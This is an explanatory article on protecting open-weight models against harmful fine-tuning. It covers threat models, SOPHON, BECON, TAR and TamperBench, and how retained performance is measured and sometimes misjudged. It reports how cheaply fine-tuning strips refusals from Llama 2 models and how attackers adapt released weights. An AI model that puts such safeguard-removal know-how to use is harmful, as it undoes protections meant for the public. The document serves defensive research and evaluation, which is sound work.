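# Resisting harmful fine-tuning without losing performance on a model's intended task

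## What is protected against harmful fine-tuning, and what has to survive?

Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model to give it a capability or behaviour that its publisher wants to withhold. It is mainly a problem for open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. In protective training, which many papers call immunization, the publisher alters the weights before release so that harmful fine-tuning fails or requires more resources. This can also make the model worse at its intended task. Researchers have measured both the protection and the loss in performance in image classifiers, image generators and language models.

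### Pretraining, fine-tuning and linear probing

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts in small steps to reduce a loss (a score of how wrong the model's outputs are). Pretraining uses a large general dataset and takes most of the computation. Fine-tuning then continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset for a new task. The pretrained network already computes useful features, such as textures and object parts in a photograph, so it needs far fewer examples than a network that starts from random weights.

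Linear probing is the form of fine-tuning that takes the least compute. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as training a new linear classifier on top of a frozen feature extractor. The fine-tuner leaves the network's features unchanged and only learns which weighted sums of them give the right answers.

For example, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs labeled with 1,000 classes, has the original task of naming those classes. Its publisher might want to stop people from adapting it to guess which country a photograph comes from, because a stalker could use that to find someone. The publisher might also hope that people will adapt it to harmless work, such as spotting disease in crop leaves. People with either goal download the same file and run the same training code,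 and only their data differ. Protective training therefore has to hinder fine-tuning on photographs labeled by country without hindering it on photographs of leaves.

### Why filters and refusals do not bind someone who holds the weights

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can screen requests and answers, watch for abuse and close accounts. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that these measures depend on the developer controlling the interface between user and model, and a developer who publishes the weights gives up that control. Publishing the weights also can't be undone, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later.

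Safeguards that ship alongside a model's weights are easy to bypass. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) reviews the options for such safeguards. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter that replaced offensive pictures with a blank image, but users could remove it by deleting a few lines of code. A licence restrains only people who respect it or whom the publisher can find and sue. Meta vetted people who requested its language model Llama, but the weights leaked onto BitTorrent.

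Developers train language models to decline harmful requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, so every copy of a model has it, but further training can remove it. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) cites experiments in which less than $200 of training brought the refusal rates of several Llama 2 models close to zero. Rosati and colleagues also searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for "uncensored" in February 2024 and got 267 results. Many such models are used for fiction or role-play, and the search found none trained explicitly for fraud, so the count is better evidence of how common it is to remove refusals than of how much harm results.

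Harmful fine-tuning also takes less skill than it may seem. Tse and colleagues note that an attacker doesn't have to write the harmful examples, since the aligned model itself will produce them when given the right prompts. And one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for people who couldn't do so themselves.

The ImageNet classifier has no refusals to remove. The only thing stopping it from naming countries is that its last layer has no outputs for them, and anyone can attach a new layer. Any obstacle that the publisher wants to survive release therefore has to be in the features.

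### The threat model

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe the contest between defender and attacker as lopsided because the defender acts only once, before release. The attacker then sees the released weights and chooses everything about the fine-tuning, including the data, the loss, the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), the learning rate (the size of each update) and how long to train. The defender can prepare for likely attacks but cannot respond to the actual attack.

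The attacker does face a limit, the attack budget of data, computation and skill. Rosati and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot afford to train a comparable model from scratch, since no change to published weights could stop someone who can. Training from scratch therefore works as a ceiling on what protection can achieve. Henderson and colleagues built their measure of success on it. For a withheld task with *n* training examples, they take the best performance an attacker can reach from the published weights and subtract the best performance the same attacker can reach from random weights:

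gain(*n*) = best result from the published weights − best result from random weights

Ideal protection reduces the accuracy gain from starting with the published weights rather than random ones to zero or below, averaged over several training-set sizes *n*. A stalker with 500 labelled photographs would then do at least as well with a blank network as with the ImageNet classifier. When data are plentiful, the aim is instead for the published weights to need as much training as random ones to reach a given accuracy. Protection can at most force an attacker to train from scratch, which a hobbyist can do for a small classifier but which takes a very large amount of computation for a large language model.

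An attacker also needs a model that still works. Zloczower and colleagues use this requirement to sort defences into two strategies. "Anchoring" tries to keep the model from learning the harmful behaviour. "Self-destruction" lets the model learn it but makes its general ability collapse in the process, so the attacker can't put the result to use. Because the attacker's training triggers the collapse, ordinary users lose no performance, provided that harmless fine-tuning does not trigger it too.

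All of this assumes that the defender knows what to block. Henderson and colleagues assume that the publisher has named the harmful use in advance and has data for it. Protecting the classifier against country guessing does not guarantee protection against, say, face recognition.

### Retention, resistance and benign trainability

A protected model has to show three things.

- **Retention** is how much of its performance on the original task the model keeps after protective training, before anyone fine-tunes it. The classifier should still name ImageNet classes about as accurately as before.
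- **Resistance** is how much more training the protected model needs to learn the withheld task, or how much worse it does after equal training. Country guessing should become slow or hopeless.
- **Benign trainability** is how well people can still fine-tune the protected model for harmless tasks. The leaf checker should take about as much work as it did with the unprotected classifier.

Rosati and colleagues set out four conditions for a successful defence, and these map onto the three requirements with one left over.

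| Condition | What it demands | Requirement it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Harmfulness stays below a set threshold during the attacker's training | Resistance |
| Stability | Performance on harmless reference data stays about the same | Retention |
| Generalization | Resistance holds against data the defender never saw | Scope of resistance |
| Trainability | Harmless fine-tuning works in about as many steps as before | Benign trainability |

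Rosati and colleagues define strong and weak resistance. In both, the defender picks a harmfulness measure *f* and a highest acceptable value φ. Strong resistance means that *f* ≤ φ no matter how many training steps the attacker takes. Weak resistance means only that *f* ≤ φ for as many steps as the defender can manage, ideally more than the attacker's budget allows. For strong resistance, they recommend theoretical guarantees, because an experiment can test only a limited number of steps and an attacker may train for longer.

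Stability requires that, before any attack, the protected model M* be about as capable as the original model M: g(M*, D) ≈ g(M, D), where g measures capability and D is a reference dataset. This is slightly broader than retention as defined above, because Rosati and colleagues also want the protected model to be no easier to trick with adversarial prompts.

Generalization means that the resistance also covers attacks using data the defender did not have. The stalker will fine-tune the classifier on different geotagged photographs from the ones its publisher used, so protection that works only on the publisher's set is worth little. A harder version of the requirement is resistance to kinds of harm that the defender's data did not contain.

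Trainability is the only condition they call optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune also keeps attackers out. They still want it, partly for security, because protection that blocks harmless training gives people with innocent projects a motive to break it. Trainability seems more important for open-weight publishers than "optional" suggests, because being able to adapt a model is much of the reason to download it.

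Zheng and colleagues give a similar three-part definition for classifiers. The withheld task must become harder to learn by linear probing, other tasks must not, and performance on the pretraining data must stay competitive. They measure difficulty by a property of the loss that governs how fast training converges. In their formal setting, however, the only "other task" is the pretraining task. A classifier could therefore meet the second condition because its ImageNet layer is easy to retrain, whether or not it can easily learn to classify crop leaves.

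A model can meet some of the requirements without meeting others. To demonstrate this, Rosati and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with seven billion parameters, to give refusals while increasing its loss on harmful answers. They then attacked it with 300 harmful question-and-answer pairs.

After 75 steps of the attack, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the protected model's answers at 1.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as before the attack. The protective training had left the loss on 100 samples of ordinary web text roughly unchanged, so by that measure retention was good. But the protected model could no longer learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured records. Under attack, its answers also became strings of function words, which suggests that it had become bad at learning anything. Its resistance was also weak, because it learned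 the harmful behaviour at learning rates above 0.00008. The demonstration was small and meant as an illustration, but it would have looked like a success if judged only by the harmfulness score and the text loss.

### From self-destructing models to language models

The idea of changing a model's weights to block fine-tuning on a harmful task goes back to Henderson and colleagues, who called the result a self-destructing model. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, has two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop changes the original weights to raise the simulated attacker's loss and lower the loss on the desired task.

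The method was tested on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with a dataset of professional biographies. The desired task was to identify the person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. With the pronouns left in, a randomly initialized model could learn to identify gender from ten examples with over 90% accuracy, so pretraining could add almost nothing. Every pronoun was therefore replaced with "they" or "their".

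The simulated attacker took up to 16 fine-tuning steps, while the real attacker took up to 1,000 and had 50 attempts at finding good training settings. The real attacker still did only about as well as if it had started from random weights, at every dataset size. An older technique, which removes gender information from the features without simulating any fine-tuning, made no visible difference once the attacker had trained.

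The blocked model kept its performance on professions, but this was a favourable test of retention because the protective training had included the profession task all along. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge this, and they leave to future work whether such a model stays easy to fine-tune for desired tasks it has not seen. The first experiment therefore tested resistance and retention, but left benign trainability mostly open.

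*IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) applies the idea to text-to-image generators. Artists could already add invisible noise to their pictures so that a model trained on them would fail to copy their style, but IMMA shifts the work from the artists to whoever releases the model. It uses the same nested structure, with an inner loop that adapts the model to an unwanted concept and an outer loop that makes the adaptation go badly. Benign trainability was an explicit goal, since Zheng and Yeh wanted the model to stay adaptable to other concepts. However, their training objective contains only the loss on the unwanted concept and no term for the generator's ordinary pictures.

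*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) covers classifiers and another class of image generators. It calls its goals "intactness" and "non-fine-tunability", which correspond to retention and resistance. Most recent work concerns language models. Zloczower and colleagues count fifteen defences between 2023 and 2026, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and find that every one has a term for preserving capability in its training objective. Including such a term does not by itself determine how much capability survives.

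### Hosted fine-tuning is a different problem

Many papers on harmful fine-tuning study another setting, fine-tuning as a service, which companies such as OpenAI and Mistral have offered. The customer uploads data, the company trains the model on it, and the customer gets to use the result. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveys this setting. The attacker controls only some fraction of the uploaded data. The company can filter the data, change the training algorithm or repair the model afterwards.

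*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts defences into immunization before fine-tuning, safeguards during it and repair after it. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for such defences, points out that only immunization can be used on open-weight models, because the other two need a provider in charge of the training. Some methods combine immunization with safeguards during fine-tuning. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) first makes the model less sensitive to harmful examples, then gives suspicious examples less weight while the customer's job runs. A publisher of open weights can use only the first step, because the second would require the attacker to run the defender's code.

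The same words also mean different things in the two settings. Huang and colleagues borrow "stability" as a goal of defence, but define it as performance on the customer's own task after fine-tuning, with and without the defence. They measure it as "finetune accuracy". If the ImageNet classifier sat behind such a service, that figure would measure how well it recognises diseased leaves after the customer's fine-tuning. This is close to benign trainability. The figure might not change even if the classifier had forgotten half of the ImageNet classes during fine-tuning.

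## How is retained performance measured?

Researchers measure retention by running the original model and the protected one on the same test, before fine-tuning either one, and comparing the scores. The result depends heavily on the test, and also on which unprotected model they use for comparison, a choice that papers often don't discuss.

### Accuracy on the original dataset

A natural way to test an image classifier is to measure its accuracy on held-out images from the dataset it learned from. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class. Zheng and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy for two classifiers, the small ResNet18 and a larger vision transformer (ViT). When they protected ResNet18 against learning to recognise car models, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.24% to 62.36%. The ViT's accuracy rose from 81.78% to 82.79%.

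An average over 1,000 classes can hide a loss on a few of them. For example, protection against country guessing might damage the features for buildings and landscapes, reducing accuracy on 20 such classes from 80% to 30%. This would add 500 mistakes in 50,000 images, lowering overall accuracy by only one point, but someone using the classifier to sort photographs of churches would see a much larger drop. Per-class accuracies come from the same test run, and the classes closest to the withheld task are the ones to check first.

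The relative immunization ratio (RIR), which compares how hard the harmful and original tasks have become to learn, can't replace accuracy as a measure of retained performance. In one run, ResNet18's accuracy fell by almost six points even though its RIR was well above 1, which indicates successful protection.

### Loss and perplexity on ordinary text

A language model's original task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from a huge mixture of sources. The closest thing to test accuracy is the average loss on held-out text, where the loss for each token is −log of the probability that the model gave it. Many papers report this as perplexity:

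perplexity = e^(average loss)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If protective training raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.05, perplexity rises from about 7.4 to 7.8.

Measuring loss on ordinary text takes little compute and doesn't require the model to answer in a particular format. But most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict from grammar and the preceding words, so a model could lose much of its chemistry knowledge, or stop following instructions, with little change in its average loss. Text loss also didn't show the damage in the Llama 2 demonstration by Rosati and colleagues.

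The choice of test text also affects the result. Few publishers release their pretraining data, so testers substitute public text that resembles it. Protective training often includes a retain set, which is harmless data meant to preserve the original performance, and a test on similar text will overstate how much of that performance the model kept. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses Wikipedia articles as the retain set in one experiment. Low perplexity on Wikipedia would then be weak evidence of how well the model handles computer code or legal contracts.

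### Benchmark suites

Because pretraining data is broad, most papers on language models use question sets instead of perplexity. MMLU has about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects, ARC covers school science, and HellaSwag involves choosing the ending that best continues a short passage. These tests are closer to what users want from a model, but each covers only a small part of it.

Nguyen and colleagues' results show why one benchmark isn't enough. Their method, BECON, makes the loss on harmful data nearly flat around the released weights, so each step of harmful fine-tuning achieves little. They applied it to Llama-2-7B and ran four benchmarks. The MMLU score fell by only half a point, which on its own would have suggested almost no loss of performance. But the score on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, fell by 4.6 points and the HellaSwag score by 3.7. The score on TruthfulQA,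 a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose by 3.6.

*TamperBench* uses a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and only 560 of its questions to save computation. This choice has some support, because when tampering cut the MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. But this evidence comes from tampered models, and it doesn't cover the case BECON illustrates, where the main benchmark holds steady while others fall.

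A benchmark score can also fall because a model fails to follow the answer format, even when it knows the answer. *TamperBench* includes a Llama 3 model protected with TAR, a defence that trains the model against simulated attackers. Before any attack, the protected model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. It left out the requested answer letter in 22% of its responses, and the automatic grader marked those responses wrong. When a language model regraded the responses by their content, the score rose to 24%. The format therefore accounts for some of the drop, but most of it is a real loss of performance.

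### Pictures of other concepts

Because image generators don't have right answers to count, Deng and colleagues measure retention with the generator's training loss. The generator predicts the noise that was added to a picture, and they compute the mean squared error of its predictions on CIFAR-100, the set of small photographs it was trained on. Protecting it against generating faces raised this error from 0.478 to 0.500. It is hard to tell from this increase whether anyone would see a difference, but they also print restored pictures for readers to compare.

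For a text-to-image generator, a tester can prompt both versions for concepts other than the withheld one, starting from the same random noise, and score the pictures. One common score measures how well each picture matches its prompt using CLIP, a network that maps pictures and captions into one space. Another score, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of many generated pictures with those of real ones. The CLIP score can miss a loss of variety or fine detail, and the Fréchet distance doesn't show which concepts suffered. If the withheld concept is Van Gogh's style, the prompts should include other painters of his period, because the model may still draw unrelated subjects such as bicycles well even if it has gotten worse at similar styles.

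One widely used score looks like a measure of retention but isn't. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, use the Similarity Gap Ratio:

SGR = 100 × (U(original) − U(protected)) / U(original)

Here U measures how closely a model's pictures match the withheld concept after fine-tuning on that concept. Li and colleagues average the SGR over three measures of visual similarity. A high SGR means strong resistance. If U measured a harmless concept instead, the same formula would measure benign trainability, and the publisher would want a value near zero. Neither version measures how well the model generates pictures before fine-tuning.

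### Performance lost before and after tampering

Two models in *TamperBench* score 18% on MMLU-Pro for different reasons. The TAR model scored 18% as its publisher released it. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary open-weight model, fell from 59% to 18% after an attacker fine-tuned it for maximum harmfulness without regard for anything else. The TAR model's loss affects everyone who uses it, while Qwen3-8B's loss affects only the attacker and would be welcome to a defender.

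*TamperBench* runs many versions of each attack and keeps the most harmful result among those that lower the model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10% relative to the same model before tampering. Without such a limit, an attack would count as successful even if it left a model that complies with every request but can no longer answer competently.

The rule doesn't limit how much performance the publisher loses by adding the defence. The unprotected Llama model starts at 45%, so an attack must leave it with at least 40.5%. The TAR model lost 27 points before the attack began, so an attack needs to leave it with only about 16%. An attack on either model can satisfy "at most 10% utility loss", but that figure excludes any performance lost to the defence.

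Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, combine both kinds of loss with resistance in a single number. They fine-tune a model on hazardous biology for 500 steps and test it at the start and after every 100 steps. Safety is the share of questions it gets wrong on WMDP-bio, a four-option test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Capability is its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. The tamper resistance score (TRS) and tamper resistance integral (TRI) are then:

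TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

The product is small whenever either factor is small, so a model must be safe and capable at the same time to score well. The published TRIs range from 0.145 to 0.358. They would be in the tens or hundreds if computed over 500 raw steps, so time appears to be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which makes the TRI an average of the TRS over time.

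In a hypothetical example, model A's capability stays at 0.70 while its safety falls steadily from 0.80 to 0.20. Model B has a capability of only 0.40 from the start, but its safety stays at 0.875.

| Fine-tuning step | TRS of model A | TRS of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.560 | 0.875 × 0.40 = 0.350 |
| 100 | 0.68 × 0.70 = 0.476 | 0.350 |
| 200 | 0.56 × 0.70 = 0.392 | 0.350 |
| 300 | 0.44 × 0.70 = 0.308 | 0.350 |
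| 400 | 0.32 × 0.70 = 0.224 | 0.350 |
| 500 | 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.140 | 0.350 |
| **TRI** | **0.350** | **0.350** |

Models A and B have equal TRIs, but without tampering, A's accuracy is 0.70 and B's is 0.40. If B is a protected version of A, the protection lowered accuracy by 30 points, and the TRI doesn't show this loss. Dahlgren and Muhamed plot capability separately from safety, and the relevant value is capability at step 0, before any tampering.

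The safety factor can also be misleading. The TAR model averaged 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for capability. A safety score of 0.917 means that the model answered only about 8% of the questions correctly, while random guessing on a four-option test would get 25% right and score 0.75 for safety. I think accuracy this far below chance more likely reflects unreadable answers than ignorance.

 *TamperBench* found exactly that fault in its TAR model, and on this measure a model that produced nothing but nonsense would be perfectly safe.

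### Judging a small drop

A test set is a sample of possible questions, so a model's score depends partly on which questions were sampled. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* independent questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1−p)/n). About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true value.

- **ImageNet:** for ResNet18 at 68.24%, √(0.6824 × 0.3176 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0021, or 0.21 points.
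- **MMLU:** for Llama-2-7B at 45.66%, √(0.4566 × 0.5434 / 14,000) ≈ 0.0042, or 0.42 points.

The difference between two separately measured scores is noisier than either score alone, because both contribute error. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 0.30 points for ImageNet and 0.60 for MMLU. ResNet18's drop of 5.88 points is therefore about 20 standard errors and can't be due to chance in which images were chosen. BECON's drop of 0.52 points on MMLU is less than one standard error, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.6.

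Smaller tests are much less precise. With *TamperBench*'s 560 questions, a score of 45% has a standard error of 2.1 points, almost half of the 4.5 points that its rule allows an attacker to lose. *TAMPERTEST* uses 100 questions per benchmark, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 5 points.

Testers can measure a difference between two models more precisely, without adding questions, by comparing their results question by question, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out, so only questions whose result changed contribute noise. The standard error of the net change, counted in questions, is roughly the square root of the number of those changed questions.

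Suppose that BECON turned 386 right answers on MMLU into wrong ones and 314 wrong answers into right ones. The net loss is 72 questions, or 0.51 points. The standard error is √700 ≈ 26 questions, or 0.19 points, so the loss would be 2.7 standard errors and probably real. If 2,800 results had changed instead, the standard error would be 0.38 points and the same net loss would remain doubtful. Readers can't work out how many results changed from two published averages, so authors need to release the answers to individual questions.

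Even with pairing, a very small test can miss differences of several points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) considers HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. A paired comparison on HumanEval has a standard error of about 4 points and can only detect differences of about 8 points or more. Averaging over repeated answers to each problem lowers the detectable difference to 2–4 points.

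These formulas give a lower limit on the uncertainty because they assume that questions are independent, and several questions about one passage are not. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small. The formulas also treat the protected model as fixed, although a second training run would give somewhat different weights. Zheng and colleagues ran their protective training three times, and ResNet18's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.17 points.

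Even if a measured drop could be due to chance, the protection may still have reduced performance. To show that any loss is small, a publisher should decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, say one point, and then check that the whole plausible range falls below that limit. The unpaired MMLU result fails this check because the loss could be 1.7 points. In the invented paired example with 700 changed results, the range is about 0.1 to 0.9 points, so the loss is probably real but acceptably small.

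### Points and error rates

Deng and colleagues protected a classifier trained on ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, and its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 96.2%. This drop of 3.4 points is smaller than ResNet18's 5.9, but the classifier's mistakes increased by a much larger factor. They rose from 2 to 19 on the 500 test images, while ResNet18's error rate rose from 31.8% to 37.6%, an increase of less than a fifth.

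The four BECON results also look different in these terms. The standard errors below are unpaired and assume that the full public question sets were used and that the scores are simple proportions of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Questions (approx.) | Accuracy before and after | Change in points | Standard error of change | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,000 | 45.66% → 45.14% | −0.52 | 0.60 | +1% |
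| ARC-Easy | 2,400 | 76.30% → 71.74% | −4.56 | 1.3 | +19% |
| HellaSwag | 10,000 | 58.96% → 55.26% | −3.70 | 0.70 | +9% |
| TruthfulQA | 800 | 38.94% → 42.54% | +3.60 | 2.4 | −6% |

The drops on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag are much larger than the noise. The gain on TruthfulQA is only 1.5 standard errors and may be due to chance, so it shouldn't count as offsetting them.

However, error rates understate the loss of performance when a model was never very accurate. If Llama-2-7B forgot everything that MMLU tests and guessed, it would score 25%, and its error rate would be only 38% higher than before. On a hard multiple-choice test, it is more informative to measure how much of its margin above guessing the model keeps.

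### The same training without the protection

Protective training is, among other things, more training. It uses new data, a new learning rate and often only some of the layers, and any of these can change a model's accuracy without making it more resistant. A fair measurement therefore needs a control: a copy of the original model that goes through the same training, with the same data, number of steps and settings, but with the protective terms switched off. The total loss then splits into two parts:

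original − protected = (original − control) + (control − protected)

The first bracket is the effect of the extra training and the second is the effect of the protection itself.

Zheng and colleagues compare their method with other ways of protecting ResNet18, but they don't report results for extra training alone. One of the alternatives, an adaptation of IMMA, made the car task no harder to learn relative to ImageNet (its RIR was 0.974), yet ImageNet accuracy fell to 63.57%, nearly as far as under their own method (62.36%). Perhaps much of the loss came from retraining a finished network and little from the protection. But IMMA also has adversarial terms, so this comparison doesn't show which caused the loss. The ViT's accuracy instead rose under every method they tried against the car task, which suggests that it had room to improve, and extra training alone might have improved it more.

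*TamperBench* shows how much a control can change the conclusion about a defence. Llama 3 models' scores on MMLU-Pro fell from about 40% to about 8% after applying CTRL, a defence that rewrites training data. The protected model kept repeating answers from the worked examples in the prompt. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same mix of datasets, without CTRL's rewriting, produced the same behaviour, and it scored 3% against CTRL's 8% when the prompt contained no worked examples. The drop therefore seems to come from the data or the training settings rather than the defence.

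The choice of comparison model can change whether protection appears to help or hurt performance, as in BECON's results for benign trainability. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the protected model solved 15.97% and the unprotected base model solved 18.17%, so protection appears to lower accuracy by 2.2 points. But BECON also trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and a model with only that refusal training solved 12.23%. Compared with that model, the protective terms raised accuracy by 3.7 points.

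The right comparison depends on what the publisher would otherwise release. If it would release the base model, the protected model should be compared with that, because users bear the total loss, whatever caused it. If it would have trained the model to refuse anyway, the control is the right starting point. In both cases, the two models should at least derive from the same original model, but Dahlgren and Muhamed compare protected versions of Llama 3 8B with an unprotected Llama 3.1 8B, a later release. The best protected version scores 0.005 higher on the TRI than the unprotected model, whose TRI changed by 0.022 when the attack's batch size was halved.

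## How does rehearsing the original task limit the loss?

A model uses many of the same features for its original task and for the withheld one, so an update that hinders harmful fine-tuning usually reduces performance on the original task too. Many protective methods limit this loss by rehearsal, meaning they keep training the model on its original data while making it resistant. In the ImageNet example, the publisher would alternate between hindering fine-tuning for country guessing and training the model on the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

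Updates that rehearse the original task and updates that resist harmful fine-tuning push the shared weights in different directions, and training tends to settle where the two balance. At that point, more training on the original task alone would usually still improve performance on it, so rehearsal reduces the loss but may not remove it. SOPHON, which Deng and colleagues built for classifiers and image generators, is a useful example because its design specifies how to trade one goal against the other.

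### A limit on lost performance, or a price for it

SOPHON starts from a constrained problem. Let f₀ be the original model, f the protected model, and φ a fine-tuning procedure that an attacker might use. The publisher looks for weights that

maximise: average loss of φ(f) on the withheld task

subject to: average of max(0, loss of f − loss of f₀) on original data < λ

The tolerance λ caps how much performance the publisher will give up. Suppose protection raises the loss by 0.2 on half of the original images and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half. The average loss hasn't changed, but the constrained value is 0.1, because max(0, ·) treats improvements as zero. A classifier therefore can't offset getting worse at churches by getting better at dogs. A λ of 0.05 would rule out the model in this example.

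Deng and colleagues consider this problem too hard to solve directly, so they minimise a weighted sum instead:

−(average loss of φ(f) on the withheld task) + μ × (average loss of f on original data)

Here μ sets how much the attacker's loss must rise to justify a given rise in the original loss. With μ = 10, raising the original loss by 0.01 is worthwhile only if it raises the attacker's loss by more than 0.1. But μ doesn't limit the total rise in the original loss. A publisher who knows how much loss is acceptable can set that limit directly through λ, whereas with μ the publisher has to train the model, measure its loss and perhaps try again. The weighted sum also drops the comparison with f₀, so improvements on dogs can offset damage to churches.

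### Suppression and reinforcement

The attacker's procedure φ is itself a training run, and no formula gives its result. SOPHON therefore simulates it, in rounds that go as follows:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on the withheld task for 50 steps, with a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size. Some copies keep the model's last layer and others start with a fresh one.
2. After each step, test the copy on separate data from the withheld task, and add up the results.
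3. Update the real model's weights so that future copies do worse. Deng and colleagues call this fine-tuning suppression.
4. Update the real model on a batch of original data with the ordinary loss. This is normal training reinforcement, the rehearsal step.

The default setting runs 800 rounds. An exact suppression update would take a lot of computation because it would have to trace how all 50 of the copy's steps depended on the starting weights. SOPHON instead uses a shortcut from meta-learning. It computes the gradient at the copy's weights and applies it to the real model's weights.

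This procedure doesn't use the multiplier μ. The balance between suppression and reinforcement depends on their learning rates (0.0003 and 0.0005, respectively) and on the number of updates of each kind, which is one per round. Multiplying the reinforcement loss by μ would probably change little, because both updates use Adam, an optimizer that rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients.

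Deng and colleagues report no experiment that varies μ or the ratio of the two loops, so their results cover only one point on the trade-off. A publisher who wanted to keep more of the original accuracy can't tell from these results how much resistance the model would lose.

### Why the usual loss is unstable in reverse

Suppression has to make a model worse at something, and the obvious way is to train it to increase its usual loss. For classifiers this is the cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right class. Its gradient with respect to the right class's score has size 1 − *p*. In ordinary training *p* approaches 1, so the updates shrink and training stabilises. When training increases the loss instead, the gradient grows towards its maximum as *p* approaches 0, and the loss has no upper limit. Deng and colleagues show runs in which the loss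 jumped abruptly or became NaN ("not a number").

SOPHON offers two replacements for cross-entropy. Inverse cross-entropy minimises −log(1 − *p*), whose gradient on the same score has size *p*. At *p* = 0.01 that gradient is 0.01, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy, so the suppression fades once the classifier is wrong. The other loss pushes the classifier towards giving all classes equal probability, and its gradient shrinks as the probabilities become equal. Deng and colleagues used these losses in more than 200 training runs and saw no instability.

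The choice between inverse cross-entropy and the equal-probability loss affects what else the model may lose. Inverse cross-entropy uses the withheld task's labels, so with photographs of faces labelled by race, it can suppress race prediction and leave other predictions from faces possible. The equal-probability loss needs only the photographs, and it suppresses every classification of them. This could be a serious drawback for country guessing, because geotagged photographs also show churches, cars and dogs that the ImageNet classifier should still name. Suppressing every classification of those photographs would work against the rehearsal.

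Image generators have the same problem because the squared error of their noise predictions has no upper limit. SOPHON instead trains the generator to predict zero noise for the withheld pictures, and the gradient shrinks as the predictions approach zero.

### What SOPHON's models kept

In the main classifier experiment, Deng and colleagues trained CAFormer, a network with 54 million parameters, on ImageNette. The withheld task was CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. The defender used half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, and the attacker used the other half. The attacker then trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data), or 5,000 updates.

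The table compares SOPHON with non-transferable learning (NTL), an earlier method that makes the released model fail on the withheld task but doesn't simulate fine-tuning. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10.

| Starting point | ImageNette accuracy before the attack | CIFAR-10 after training the whole network | CIFAR-10 after training a new last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.6% | 84.8% | 44.5% |
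| NTL | 90.2% | 84.4% | 56.2% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 15.2% | 10.4% |
| Random weights | – | 62.7% | – |

With this recipe, the attacker would get far better results by training a network from scratch than by fine-tuning the protected one. Replacing the protected network's last layer and then training the whole network also reached only 13.3%. NTL lost much more of the original accuracy than SOPHON and gave almost no resistance, so a larger loss on the original task doesn't by itself make a model harder to fine-tune.

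Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other networks. They suggest that larger networks may be better at combining the two goals, since the protected accuracies roughly follow the number of parameters. But the unprotected accuracies do too. Converted into errors on the 500 test images, the results look like this:

| Network | Parameters | Errors before protection | Errors after protection | Added errors |
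|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAFormer | 53.9 million | 2 | 19 | 17 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 4 | 22 | 18 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 million | 5 | 26 | 21 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 7 | 25 | 18 |
| VGG | 9.6 million | 23 | 44 | 21 |

Protection added between 17 and 21 errors to every network. A spread of four images is too small to show that size helps.

It is unclear whether the damage is greater when the withheld task resembles the original one. ImageNette and CIFAR-10 both contain dogs and trucks, while the digit collections MNIST and SVHN contain neither. Protecting CAFormer against CIFAR-10 left the most errors, 19, compared with 12 for MNIST and 11 for SVHN. But protecting it against CINIC, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, left only 12. Differences this small could come from the choice of test images or from chance in training.

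Deng and colleagues fine-tune the protected classifier only on tasks it was meant to resist, so their experiments provide little evidence about whether it also became hard to train for harmless ones.

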